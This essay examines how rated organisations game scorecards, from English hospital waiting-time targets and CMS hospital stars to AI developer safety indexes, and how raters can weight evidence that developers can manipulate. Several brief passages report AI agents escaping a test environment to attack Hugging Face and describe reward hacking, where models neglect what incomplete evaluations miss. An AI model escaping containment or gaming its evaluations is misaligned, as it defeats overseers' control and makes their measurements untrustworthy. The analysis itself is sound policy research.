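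Each rating combined about 50 kinds of targets, a few of which the government labelled "key". Managers of organisations that did badly faced public embarrassment and a higher risk of losing their jobs, while organisations that did well could expect less supervision. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) call this system "targets and terror" and compare it to Soviet production targets.

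Waiting times fell sharply. In 2002, 23% of patients spent more than four hours in an emergency department. By the spring of 2004, only 5.3% did, although more people were using the departments. Waits for planned admissions also fell. According to official figures, almost nobody in England had been waiting more than a year in March 2003, compared with 10% of waiting patients in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. Those countries had similar health services but did not publish star ratings or punish managers in the same way.

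Ambulance services show how much the penalties mattered. Since 1996, the government had wanted them to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but by 1999–2000 some still managed only about 40%. The government then kept the same target but made it a key target for the 2002–03 star ratings, which increased the penalty for missing it. By the end of that year, even the worst service reached almost 70%.

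### Eight minutes and four hours

Some of the reported improvement in ambulance response times was not real. Inspectors found that about a third of ambulance services had "corrected" their times. In honest records, the number of arrivals falls gradually after the most common response time, with some random variation. Records at some of these services instead showed a large spike at eight minutes and very few arrivals just afterwards, which strongly suggested that staff had changed times between eight and nine minutes to less than eight.

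Services could also change which calls counted. The proportion of emergencies they classed as life-threatening ranged from under 10% to over 50%, too wide a range for differences between patients to explain. It was also unclear when the eight minutes began. Some services allegedly moved ambulances from the countryside to towns, where they could reach more people in time. This would have left rural patients waiting longer, and the single percentage in the ratings would not have shown it.

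Emergency departments also found ways to meet the four-hour target. Thomas and Uminsky describe cancelled operations and queues of ambulances. Some departments brought in extra staff while the government was measuring their performance, as a nursing home might before an expected inspection. Waiting times also clustered around four hours, though less sharply than ambulance times did around eight minutes.

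Patient surveys suggest that emergency care did get faster, but by less than hospitals reported. The share of patients who said they had spent less than four hours in the emergency department rose from 69% in the 2002–03 survey to 77% in 2004–05, when the official figure was 96%. This eight-point rise is better evidence of real improvement than the official figures.

The worst recorded harm came from a waiting-time target for eye patients' first appointments. One large hospital met the target by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result. The hospital had reported new patients' waiting times truthfully, and those patients did see a doctor sooner.

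Deliberate falsification seems to have been less common than these other tactics. In 2002, auditors spot-checked 41 hospital organisations and found errors in at least one waiting-time measure at 19, but evidence of deliberate misreporting at only three. Another investigation found that nine organisations had improperly altered their waiting lists, affecting almost 6,000 patients' records. At five of the nine, the changes became known only after pressure from outsiders.

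Nobody checked the data systematically, so the extent of the gaming is unknown. Bevan and Hood point out that the government had little reason to look for it, because ministers also benefited from the reported improvements. They accept that the improvements were dramatic on paper but say nobody can tell how far gaming, or worse care elsewhere, offset them. The writer Nicholas Timmins was more positive, writing in a passage quoted by LSE that there was "no doubt" the approach had worked in England by making managers concentrate on waiting times.

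Timmins is probably right about waiting times, given how differently the rest of the United Kingdom fared. But the stars were a poor guide to medical care. Researchers found no relationship between a hospital's stars and the quality of its adult critical care, and a three-star hospital could have a dangerously bad department.

### How American hospitals get their stars

CMS, an American government agency, has given hospitals an Overall Hospital Quality Star Rating of one to five stars since 2016. The original system combined dozens of measures in seven groups, according to *Overall Hospital Quality Star Rating Methodology for Public Release in CY 2021* (2021), a presentation by AAMC, an association of American medical schools and teaching hospitals. Deaths, safety, readmissions and patients' experience each counted for 22% of the score. The other three groups counted for 4% each and covered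 how effective care was, how prompt it was and whether hospitals ordered unnecessary scans.

CMS calculated a score for each group and then combined the scores using these weights. A computer program sorted hospitals with similar overall scores into five clusters, and each cluster received a different number of stars. The cut-offs were not permanent, so a hospital's stars depended partly on how other hospitals performed.

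People at CMS chose the weight of each group of measures, but a statistical method called a latent variable model set the weights of the measures within each group. The model assumes that a single hidden quality, such as a hospital's overall safety, influences all the measures in a group. It estimates that quality from the data and gives more weight to the measures that seem most closely related to it. The weights depend on how much hospitals' results vary and which results tend to rise and fall together, so new data could change them even if nobody at CMS had decided that one kind of harm mattered more than another.

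### How Rush lost two stars

In May 2018, Rush University Medical Center in Chicago learned that its rating was about to drop from five stars to three. The hospital had improved in many areas, according to Chicago Booth, so the news shocked its managers. They recreated CMS's calculations to find the reason for the drop.

Rush found that one of the eight safety measures accounted for about 98% of a hospital's safety score. In the first four releases of the ratings, that measure was PSI-90, which combines several kinds of harm to patients. In the new release, it was complications after hip and knee replacements, according to Healthcare Facilities Today's *Hospital says CMS star rating system has been wrong for two years*. Relias Media's *Medical Center Says CMS Star Ratings Miscalculated* reported that CMS disputed Rush's findings.

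An invented hospital shows how much this switch could matter. Suppose its PSI-90 result is one point better than average, its hip and knee result is one point worse, and its other six safety results are average. Its results stay exactly the same from one release to the next, but the measure with 98% of the weight changes:

Before: about 0.98 × 1 = 0.98

After: about 0.98 × (-1) = -0.98

Its safety score falls by 1.96 points. Safety counts for 22% of the total, so its overall score falls by

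1.96 × 0.22 = 0.43 points

If all eight safety measures had counted equally, the hospital's safety score would have been zero both times. It could lose a star or more without harming any more patients, and a hospital with the opposite results could gain a star without becoming safer.

Dan Adelman of the University of Chicago's business school said that a hospital could improve on every measure and still get a lower rating. An unpredictable formula is hard to game, but it gives managers little reason to improve care, because they cannot tell whether better care will raise their rating.

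Hospital groups objected to the large swings, and CMS did not update the ratings for 15 months. A CMS official defended the model in July 2018, but the agency later considered dropping it, according to CALS Program's *CMS considers tossing hospital star-rating methodology*, a repost of a trade-press article.

CMS replaced the model in the April 2021 ratings. It now uses a simple average of a hospital's results within each group, so no single measure can dominate. It also merged the three smallest groups into one, called Timely and Effective Care, and began comparing hospitals with others that have data for the same number of groups, according to AAMC (2021). Hospital managers can now estimate how much a better result will add to their hospital's score, whether they want to improve care or only the numbers.

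### A limit on stars for unsafe hospitals

An average lets a hospital make up for poor safety with good results elsewhere. Suppose a hospital is one point better than average in mortality, readmission, patient experience and timely care, but 1.5 points worse in safety. The merged group has the 12% weight of the three groups it replaced, so the hospital's overall score is

(0.22 × 3 × 1) + (0.12 × 1) + (0.22 × -1.5) = 0.45

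If hospitals needed a score of about 0.40 for five stars that year, this one would get them despite its poor safety record. If its safety score then fell from -1.5 to -2, its overall score would drop by 0.11 points, but it could recover them by raising its patient experience score by half a point, perhaps with quieter rooms and friendlier staff.

CMS has now restricted this kind of trade-off. In November 2025, it announced that hospitals in the worst quarter for safety could no longer receive five stars (CMS, 2025). The rule applies to the 2026 ratings and covers hospitals with scores on at least three safety measures, according to the National Rural Health Association's *CY 2026 OPPS final rule summary* (2025). CMS applies the cap after its computer program assigns the stars, so the invented hospital would get four stars, however friendly its staff became, until its safety score rose out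 of the worst quarter.

From 2027, CMS plans to replace the cap with a tougher rule that takes one star away from every hospital that ranks in the bottom quarter for safety. The two penalties are not cumulative, and no hospital can fall below one star, according to Becker's ASC.

| Stars before the safety rule | Stars under the 2026 cap | Stars under the rule from 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 4 |
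| 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

When CMS tested the cap on the 2024 ratings, only 14 of 2,847 hospitals would have lost a star, according to Mondaq's *CMS updates pay price rules and adds new quality steps for 2026*. Most hospitals with very poor safety scores already had fewer than five stars, so the cap would not have changed their ratings. The rule for 2027 would have lowered 459 ratings, about 16%.

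Under the 2027 rule, a hospital with poor safety can still gain stars by improving in other areas. If those improvements raise its rating before the penalty from three stars to four, its published rating rises from two to three. But it cannot get more than four stars without improving its safety score.

Both rules make the boundary of the worst quarter much more important. A hospital just below it can escape the penalty by harming slightly fewer patients, or by recording slightly less of the harm. The boundary also depends on other hospitals' results, so a hospital could become safer and still lose a star because others improved more. A hospital scored on only two safety measures escapes the penalty, however bad those scores are.

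## What the cases share and how AI developers differ

The argument that AI developers will game their scorecards has four premises:

1. Developers care about their scores.
2. They control much of the evidence behind those scores.
3. Changing the evidence costs them less than changing their practice.
4. Raters cannot tell which of the two has changed.

If all four conditions are true, a developer that wants a higher score will usually start by changing the evidence behind it. The universities and nursing homes that misreported their figures met all four conditions for years. AI developers meet the last three about as well, but it is much less clear how much they care about their scores.

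### Testing the premises

People had obvious reasons to care about most of the older ratings. Law school deans and English hospital managers could lose their jobs over a bad result, and a college that rose one place got about 1% more applications. There seems to be no comparable figure for the effect of a safety score on an AI developer.

AI developers control more of the evidence used to score them than most hospitals do. SaferAI and the Foundation Model Transparency Index score only what developers disclose, and developers write most of the evidence for 23 of the AI Safety Index's 37 indicators. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies using only what the companies published. They acknowledge that companies "themselves control their scores by deciding what information to publish", but consider this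 method fairer than using leaks or press reports.

Developers can also limit independent testing, since testing a model before its release requires their permission. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, would not get access to the two companies' new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

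Changing the evidence is usually easier than changing practice, and for AI developers it can be far easier. A few documents could lift xAI out of the failing grades, while restraint in practice can mean delaying a product or losing a customer. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model and forfeited the contract. Documents carry risks too, since they can reveal trade secrets or expose a company to fines under California's SB 53, but the losses are rarely as large.

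Raters in other fields caught misreporting when they had a second set of records to check against, such as hospital bills for falls. AI raters seldom have one. Stelling and colleagues say that without independent audits, outsiders cannot tell a careful company with thin documents from a careless one with detailed documents. Reviewers can notice when a company breaks a promise to publish something, as Mistral did, but rarely when it breaks a promise about its internal practices.

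Sometimes even the developer does not know its own practices. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face. If OpenAI had told a rater in June that it watched its agents closely, it might have sincerely believed this and been wrong. The AI Safety Index ranked OpenAI first in Risk Assessment in July, using evidence collected before the attack. That grade covers how companies test models for dangerous abilities. It does not directly cover whether companies can contain the models during those tests, but few readers would make the distinction.

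### The ratings compared

| Rating | Main evidence | Who supplies it | Outside checks | What a better score is worth | Gaming observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | Disclosures, commitments and practices, with a few outcomes | Mostly developers | Independent model tests and press reports, but no inspections | Not measured | None documented |
| SaferAI's ratings | Commitments | Developers | None on whether developers keep them | Not measured | None documented |
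| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Disclosures | Developers | Researchers check that an answer exists, but can rarely check that it is true | Not measured | None documented |
| U.S. News rankings | Practices, outcomes and reputation | Mostly universities | Few until outsiders raised doubts | About 1% more applications per place for a college | False figures, loose definitions of "employed" |
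| Shanghai ranking | Outcomes such as citations and prizes | Data companies, partly from researchers' own statements | Clarivate's screening of researchers | Not measured, but some universities paid to rise | Paid affiliations |
| Nursing-home stars | Inspections, staffing and residents' health | Inspectors, homes and insurance claims | Payroll records and some audits | A small effect on families' choices | Unreported falls, false diagnoses |
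| New York surgery report cards | Deaths, adjusted for patients' health | Hospitals | State reviews of medical records | Surgeons with poor ratings more often stopped practising | Refusing very sick patients |
| English star ratings | Mostly waiting times | Hospitals and ambulance services | Occasional spot checks | Managers' jobs and lighter supervision | Altered times, cancelled appointments |

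Organisations gamed whatever part of the evidence they controlled. Universities that supplied their own figures could misstate them. Surgeons could not easily hide deaths, so they changed whom they operated on. AI developers control how they word their policies and what they publish, so rewording and selective disclosure are the forms of gaming to expect.

### What a better grade is worth to a developer

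Developers have said little about their grades, and their replies have been generic. After the December 2025 edition of the AI Safety Index, Google DeepMind said it would "continue to innovate on safety and governance at pace with capabilities", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). xAI sent an apparently automated reply, "Legacy media lies". The American Bazaar reported that OpenAI said it shares its safety frameworks and research to help advance industry standards.

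After coming last in July 2026, Mistral engaged more with the criticism. It told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights, because their customers can build in their own safety controls. Mistral was defending its business model and did not say it would change anything to get a better grade.

Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the institute's survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. The companies showed little interest at first, but more than half now answer it. Tegmark has a stake in the index being influential, but answering takes employees' time, so the replies are some evidence that companies care. When he spoke to Kulp in 2025, his example of a company improving was Google's transparency about its whistleblowing policy. That is a change in disclosure, and by July 2026 Google still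 had not published the policy itself.

According to Wan and colleagues, the transparency index also led some developers to set up internal processes for deciding what to disclose for the 2024 edition. But the share of developers that agreed to submit reports was much smaller the next year. Wan and colleagues concluded that scores mostly reflect how much each company prioritizes transparency, rather than industry-wide pressure.

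A good grade could help a company hire people who worry about AI risk. Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that safety researchers had publicly quit OpenAI and Anthropic, so some employees care enough about safety to leave. But employees can see how their company behaves, so a grade would probably matter more to applicants. How many applicants look at grades is unknown.

It is hard to find an insurer that has changed a premium or an investor that has changed a decision because of an AI scorecard, though such decisions are usually private, so examples may exist. The evidence that business customers care about transparency is slightly better, since the top three companies on the transparency index all focus on selling to businesses. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests that some government buyers want fewer restrictions, regardless of how scorecards rate those restrictions.

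Scorecards have had a clearer influence on law. According to Wan and colleagues, the transparency index contributed to the EU AI Act's disclosure rules for general-purpose models and to a bill in the US Congress. Even a developer that ignores its score therefore has reason to care which questions raters ask, because those questions may later become legal requirements. A reputation for safety may also help a company influence new laws. In *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, Burke asked what the two companies had to gain from warning about their own technology and reported that they were seeking to shape how governments control it.

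Developers leave many easy points unclaimed, which may be the best evidence of how strong the incentive to game ratings is. xAI stopped answering the AI Safety Index's survey, although a reply earns credit. SaferAI publishes the clauses that would earn a company 54%, yet no company has scored above 34%. If developers valued high scores a lot, at least one would probably have copied more of those clauses. Fear of legal liability may explain some of their reluctance, but the simplest explanation is that most developers do not value the points much.

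Even Anthropic dropped its best-known promise, though it probably has the most to lose from a bad grade because it always comes first in the AI Safety Index.

The incentive to game ratings could grow quickly, as it did for English ambulance services once their eight-minute target became a key part of the star ratings. An AI scorecard could become as important to developers if a regulator, an insurer or a large customer started using it.

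### No documented case of gaming

Nobody seems to have documented an AI developer deliberately gaming a scorecard. The calculations of what xAI and Google could gain by publishing or rewording documents show only that the scoring rules make gaming possible.

The closest evidence concerns how developers describe changes to their frameworks. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of these documents with the accompanying changelogs and announcements. When developers weakened a commitment, their account failed to make the change clear 70% of the time, compared with 52% when they strengthened one. A company that wanted to look better than it was might produce this pattern, but Zhu does not infer a motive. Changelog writers may simply be keener to report new safeguards than deleted ones.

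Most of the changes were the opposite of what a company would do to game SaferAI's ratings. Zhu found that 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them, and SaferAI gives fewer points for weaker wording.

The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that developers behave honestly. U.S. News had ranked Columbia for more than 30 years before a professor compared its figures with public records. The first edition of the transparency index came out in October 2023, and nobody outside a developer can check its answers against its records.

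### How AI developers differ from hospitals and universities

The three AI scorecards each cover nine to thirteen companies, whereas CMS rates 14,700 nursing homes. Gaming is harder with so few companies, because a reviewer can read each one's main documents and remember which promises it broke. But inspectors found altered ambulance times because the records showed an implausible spike at eight minutes, and nine policies are too few for a similar statistical test.

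In such a small field, raters may also end up working for the companies they rate. Kevin Klyman, one of the transparency index's main contributors, started a role at Google in October 2025. Wan and colleagues disclose this and say that all scores were final by then and that a colleague independently reviewed his contributions. There is no sign that Google benefited.

The biggest difference is that the worst outcomes are very rare, which makes gaming easier because results cannot expose a misleading score. Suppose a careful developer has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and a careless one has a 1% chance. The chance of each getting through five years without one is

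Careful: 0.999⁵ = 99.5%

Careless: 0.99⁵ = 95.1%

A reader who at first thinks a company is equally likely to be careful or careless learns almost nothing from five clean years. The probability that it is careless falls from 50% to

0.951 / (0.951 + 0.995) = 48.9%

Hospitals provide far more data on deaths than AI developers do on catastrophes. Yet in 2015 New York could show an unusual death rate at only one of 38 hospitals, although several performed hundreds of operations each. Smaller AI incidents are more common and give raters some information, but a company that is good at preventing them can still be bad at preventing catastrophes.

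AI products and policies also change faster than nursing homes do. This makes long-term gaming harder, because a developer cannot prepare for indicators that do not exist yet. The transparency index introduced 55 new ones in 2025. But frequent changes help a developer keep credit for a promise it has dropped, at least until the rater notices. Zhu found nine cases in which a developer replaced a document without a new version label. Two of these replacements significantly changed the developer's commitments.

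Expert judgement makes individual points harder to target, since developers do not know which evidence influenced a reviewer, but they do know who the reviewers are. Axios noted that several members of the AI Safety Index's panel share significant concerns about advanced AI. One reviewer, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation, and the index includes an indicator on companies' engagement with such regulation. A developer could write its documents to appeal to these reviewers, or decide, as Mistral may have, that it is unlikely to please them.

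Few people seem to choose an AI product because of its safety grade, which weakens developers' incentive to game the grades. But ratings can also put pressure on organizations when someone has the power to punish a bad score, as happened with England's star ratings. AI developers will face that kind of pressure only if regulators start to use the grades.

### The case for rewarding commitments

Raters still have a reason to give some credit for promises, because a published promise gives other people something to hold a company to. An employee, journalist or watchdog who thinks a release is reckless can point to the clause it breaks. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking its own framework only because OpenAI had published one, and Nolan (2026) reported that the company could face millions of dollars in fines.

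A company's safety claims can also expose it to lawsuits. In November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, accusing it of deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. These are only allegations, and the state also argues that the testing itself endangered the public. But OpenAI would be less exposed to a claim of deception if it had made no such assurances.

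A promise can also change what a company does, even if the company makes it for the sake of its reputation. Managers may assign staff and budgets to a published goal, and a difficult goal can focus their attention. Climate pledges are a useful test because researchers can measure emissions. A net zero pledge commits a company to cutting its greenhouse gas emissions and offsetting the rest, usually by about 2050. In a sample of 1,974 companies, the number with such a pledge rose from 34 in 2019 to 1,276 in 2024 (Dietz and Hastreiter, 2026, *Corporate Net Zero Targets*).

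Dietz and Hastreiter compared companies before and after they made a pledge, and with similar companies that had not made one. They found little evidence of large or immediate cuts in emissions. Their estimates mostly suggested gradual cuts but were too imprecise to confirm them. Some of the more demanding management practices improved, particularly at companies that pledged early. These improvements often began shortly before the pledge, so the pledge may have reflected change already under way as much as it caused it. By analogy, an AI developer that promises safety drills may already be planning them, and a rater would be right to give the promise some credit.

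### Kept and abandoned commitments

Climate targets also show what can happen when raters reward promises without checking whether companies keep them. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) found that of 1,041 companies with emissions targets for 2020, 61% met their target, 9% missed it and 31% stopped mentioning it without reporting the result. Some companies in this last group had replaced their target with a more ambitious one. But 63% of the group's companies with a target for total emissions would have missed it.

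Environmental rating agencies raised companies' scores when the companies announced targets, but did not significantly lower them when the companies missed those targets. The press reported only three of the 88 failures, and all three companies had admitted failing in their own reports. The share prices of two of them, Kraft Heinz and FedEx, fell after the coverage. Two cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that a company may be better off hiding a failure than admitting it.

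Investors seem to react differently to promises that look expensive to keep. *Corporate Emissions Target Announcements* (2025), by the same three researchers, examined 2,417 announcements and found that share prices fell on average, and fell more when the company's disclosures were credible. The companies whose shares fell most later cut their emissions more. A promise that costs a company something up front may therefore be better evidence of later action than a free one, which is a reason to give more weight to commitments that a regulator can enforce.

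At the Seoul summit in 2024, twenty companies promised to publish safety frameworks, but *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight had not done so. Wang and colleagues scored companies on their earlier promises to the White House. The average score was 53%, and scores ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. A low score does not show that a company broke its promises, because Wang and colleagues gave no point where they could not find public evidence that the company had kept them.

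Zhu traced about 540 written commitments through twelve framework revisions by seven companies, counting some more than once because several companies revised their frameworks repeatedly. Developers weakened, removed or relocated 230 of them, or about 43%, and added 173 new ones. Zhu coded the documents with help from AI models, and no second person coded them independently, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

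Many of these changes were easy to miss. Google DeepMind had said that a model would reach one danger threshold if it sped up AI research substantially, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate. The next version of its framework replaced the figure and the dates with "historical rates". Google announced that it had "sharpened" its thresholds. Across the eight revisions that came with any explanation, the explanations left 64% of the important changes unclear and did not mention 30% at all. xAI published no explanation for its four revisions.

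Employees, journalists and courts can hold a company to a promise only if they notice when the promise changes. Anthropic has made changes easier to notice than other developers have, by publishing a marked-up copy showing every edit for five of its seven revisions. It did not publish one for version 3.0, its largest revision, which dropped the promise to pause. California now requires large developers to publish a justification when they materially change their framework, but the justification need not list every commitment that changed. In the three explained revisions before the law took effect, 60% of changes were unclear, compared with 67% in the five after it. Eight revisions are too few to judge the law by, but there is no sign yet that it has made changes easier to spot.

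## Choosing and weighting evidence that companies can influence

A rater that gives credit for promises still has to decide how much they should count against evidence that developers do not write themselves. A small model shows what this decision changes. Suppose a developer can put effort into substance, which makes its AI models safer, and into presentation, which only makes its documents look better. Call the amounts s and p. Documents show the two added together, while tests show s plus some random error. If the rater gives documents the weight w_d and tests the weight w_t, the developer can expect a score of

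w_d(s + p) + w_t·s

Its effort costs 2s² + p²/2, so one unit of substance costs four times as much as one unit of presentation, and each further unit of either costs more than the last. The developer adds effort of each kind until a little more would cost as much as it earns:

4s = w_d + w_t, so s = (w_d + w_t) / 4

p = w_d

If the rater gives documents all the weight, safety (s) is 0.25 and presentation (p) is 1. The developer scores 1.25, and four-fifths of that is presentation. If documents get a weight of 0.2 and tests get 0.8, s stays at 0.25 but p falls to 0.2. The developer's score drops to 0.29, although its models are just as safe.

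Moving weight from documents to tests does not change the amount of substance, because substance improves both the documents and the test results. Each unit of it earns w_d + w_t, and that total stays the same however the rater divides the weight. The shift removes most of the presentation and makes the score more accurate, but it gives the developer no extra reason to be safe.

Substance will increase only if the score matters more to the developer. If a regulator's use of the score doubled its value to the developer, weights of 0.2 and 0.8 would act like 0.4 and 1.6. Substance would double to 0.5 and presentation to 0.4. With all the weight on documents, substance would also double, but presentation would rise from 1 to 2. A rater that expects its scores to become important should reduce the weight on documents before that happens.

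Random error limits how much weight a scorecard can usefully put on tests. Suppose the error in a test has a standard deviation of 0.2, and one of two developers has 0.1 more substance than the other but the same presentation. With 0.8 of the weight on tests, the safer developer would score lower about one time in three. Averaging four independent tests would reduce this to about one time in five. Raters can do this with a cheap benchmark but not with rare accidents.

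### When paperwork and safety work need the same staff

The model assumes that writing documents does not slow down safety work. This is plausible if a communications team writes them, but less so if the engineers do.

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Holmstrom and Milgrom studied workers who divide their attention among several tasks. They concentrated on the case where the burden on a worker depends only on total attention, so that higher pay for one task draws attention away from the others. Their example is a plan to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking to drill the basic skills being tested. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that an employer may do best to pay a fixed wage, even if it can measure some of the work well.

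Adding s·p/2 to the developer's costs gives the effort model a mild version of this conflict, because more of either kind of effort raises the marginal cost of the other.

| | Weight on documents | Weight on tests | Substance | Presentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate staff | 1.0 | 0 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Separate staff | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Shared staff | 1.0 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.93 |
| Shared staff | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.08 |

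When the same engineers do safety work and prepare documents, shifting a scorecard's weight from documents to tests raises substantive safety work by 80%. A scorecard based only on documents does harm in this case because it takes engineers away from safety work.

Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that an employer can encourage a task either by rewarding it or by reducing the rewards for tasks that compete with it. The second method is useful to a rater that cannot measure something important. For example, outsiders can hardly tell how well a developer protects its models from theft, but if the developer's security engineers also write its documentation, giving fewer points for documentation might leave them more time for security.

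### Giving documents less weight than they seem to deserve

In the effort model, every developer has the same costs and adds the same amount of presentation, so a rater could subtract that amount. The ranking goes wrong when some developers are better at presentation than others, for example because they employ more policy writers.

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, worked out how much weight a rater should give evidence when people differ both in quality and in their ability to game. In their main numerical example, quality and gaming ability vary by the same amount and are unrelated. The right weight would be 1 if nobody gamed. But if the rater uses that weight and people game in response, then even after it subtracts the average amount of gaming, its average squared error is as large as if it had ignored the evidence and given everyone the same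 score.

A rater that noticed the problem might collect new data and estimate a lower weight. People would then game less, so the rater would have to estimate the weight again, and it could repeat this until the weight settled at about 0.68. Frankel and Kartik show that 0.59 is better. Lowering the weight slightly from 0.68 hardly worsens the rater's use of the evidence it has, but it discourages gaming, which improves the evidence. The average squared error falls by about 9%.

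The rater then has to resist changing the weight back. Once people game less, the weight that best fits the data will be about 0.74, but using it would encourage them to start gaming again.

This result assumes that the rater uses a simple linear formula, sticks to it and cares only about accuracy. If the rater also values the effort developers put into raising the measure, the result can reverse. The Foundation Model Transparency Index is meant to get developers to publish more, which is a good reason to reward disclosure heavily. The result also depends on which developers game most. If the least careful developers are the best at gaming, their documents understate how much they differ from careful developers. In that case, the most accurate weight can be above 1 when gaming is mild.

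Nobody has measured how much AI developers differ in their ability to game ratings, and nine companies are too few to estimate it well, so a rater cannot reuse the figure of 0.59. Raters can still follow the general advice to give documents somewhat less weight than past data would justify, and to reduce that weight further as the stakes rise.

*Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2019) extended the analysis to scores that combine several kinds of evidence. The most accurate score usually gives some kinds too little weight and others too much, so that it remains right on average. The weight on a kind of evidence tends to need a larger cut if people differ greatly in their ability to distort it. Frankel and Kartik give the example of credit scores, which should rely relatively more on the length of a borrower's credit history if that is harder to manipulate than the share of available credit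 they use.

Ball's method works only if readers see the score without the evidence behind it. A bank that saw both would reweight the evidence to suit itself, and borrowers would again have the old incentive to manipulate it. All three AI raters publish much of their evidence, so a regulator or investor could reweight it too. Hiding the evidence would probably be a mistake, since outsiders could no longer find errors like those EleutherAI found in the transparency index.

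### When a score can reward real work

Frankel and Kartik, like Ball, treat effort to raise a score as waste. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, asked when a score can instead lead people to do useful work. In their example, a teacher grades students on a test and on homework. An hour of studying adds two points to each. An hour spent preparing to cheat on the test adds three points to the test alone, and an hour copying answers adds three to the homework alone.

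If only the test counts, cheating is the best use of a student's time. If both parts of the grade count equally, an hour of studying earns two points and an hour of cheating or copying earns 1.5, so students study. Studying remains the best choice as long as each part has between one-third and two-thirds of the weight. Matching an hour of studying on both parts would take 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, or 80 minutes in total.

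If the shortcuts added five points an hour, the same student would need only 24 minutes of each, or 48 minutes in total. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that no sensible grading rule can then make students study. By their test, a score can work unless people can get the same results with less effort by taking shortcuts.

AI developers can game documents by rewording them, and tests by training their models on well-known benchmarks. If the numbers were the same as in the classroom example, giving tests 0.8 of the weight would be a mistake, because an hour of training for the benchmark would earn 2.4 points and an hour of real safety work only two. The effort model favoured tests on the assumption that nobody could game them. A rater that uses familiar benchmarks should combine them with evidence that developers would need a different shortcut to game. Majka and El-Mhamdi also suggest combining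 several measures of the same goal, but leave the method to future research.

Even new tests cover only part of what matters. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory to AI models rather than companies. It proves that, under its assumptions, a model trained against an incomplete evaluation will put too little effort into what the evaluation leaves out. The gap grows when models use tools, because an evaluator has to check how the tools work together. If every pair of tools can interact, ten tools create at least 55 things to check, counting each tool and each pair, and 20 create at least 210. A rater that only doubles its testing budget when the number of tools doubles will therefore cover a smaller share of what needs checking.

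Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that the rater knows how much each kind of effort improves each kind of evidence. No AI rater knows this, so it cannot calculate the right weights the way the teacher can. It can at least look for indicators on which a few hours of writing would raise a company's score more than months of engineering.

### Averages or minimum requirements

A rater can average a developer's results or require it to reach a minimum in particular areas. Kleinberg and Raghavan found that if some rule that never penalises better evidence can produce the desired mix of work, a weighted sum can too. In their model, a rater therefore does not need minimums to direct effort.

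A better argument for minimums is that readers may not notice a serious weakness behind a good average. The American government now limits the star ratings of unsafe hospitals for this reason. The AI Safety Index could similarly fail any company that gets an F in Current Harms. Under that rule, xAI could not have escaped a failing grade by improving its documents without also dealing with the harms that Grok caused. A stricter rule that capped each company's overall grade at its lowest domain grade would reduce Anthropic's from a C+ to a D+.

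A minimum requirement gives a company little reason to improve once it has passed, whereas a score always rewards further improvement. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) adapts Kleinberg and Raghavan's approach to pass-or-fail decisions and assumes that people do enough to pass with reasonably high probability.

Gaming also makes it harder to set the pass mark. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) finds that when people can inflate their test scores, a rater can gain by setting the pass mark above the standard it wants, but never by setting it below. Suppose a developer that deserves 50 points is safe enough, and any developer can add up to five points through presentation. A pass mark of 55 is more accurate than one of 50 because it keeps out developers that deserve less than 50, but it also forces an honest developer that deserves exactly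 50 to game its score by five points to pass.

Random error is a bigger problem for minimums than for averages, where a mistake in one area can offset a mistake in another. Suppose a company deserves to pass in all six domains of the AI Safety Index but has a 5% chance of failing each by mistake. If the errors are independent, its chance of failing at least one is

1 - 0.95⁶ = 26%

One or two minimum standards would be safer than six, and they should rely on evidence that the developer does not supply. A minimum standard for the wording of a safety framework would mostly lead developers to improve the wording rather than their safety practices.

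### Published or partly undisclosed criteria

Publishing the criteria lets companies see what to improve and outsiders check the scores, but it also shows companies where to find easy points. Jeremy Bentham made a case for withholding such details in 1830, arguing that candidates for the civil service would have to study every subject if they did not know which ones the examiners would choose. After law schools had gamed its rankings, U.S. News signalled in 2010 that it would become less open about key details of its method.

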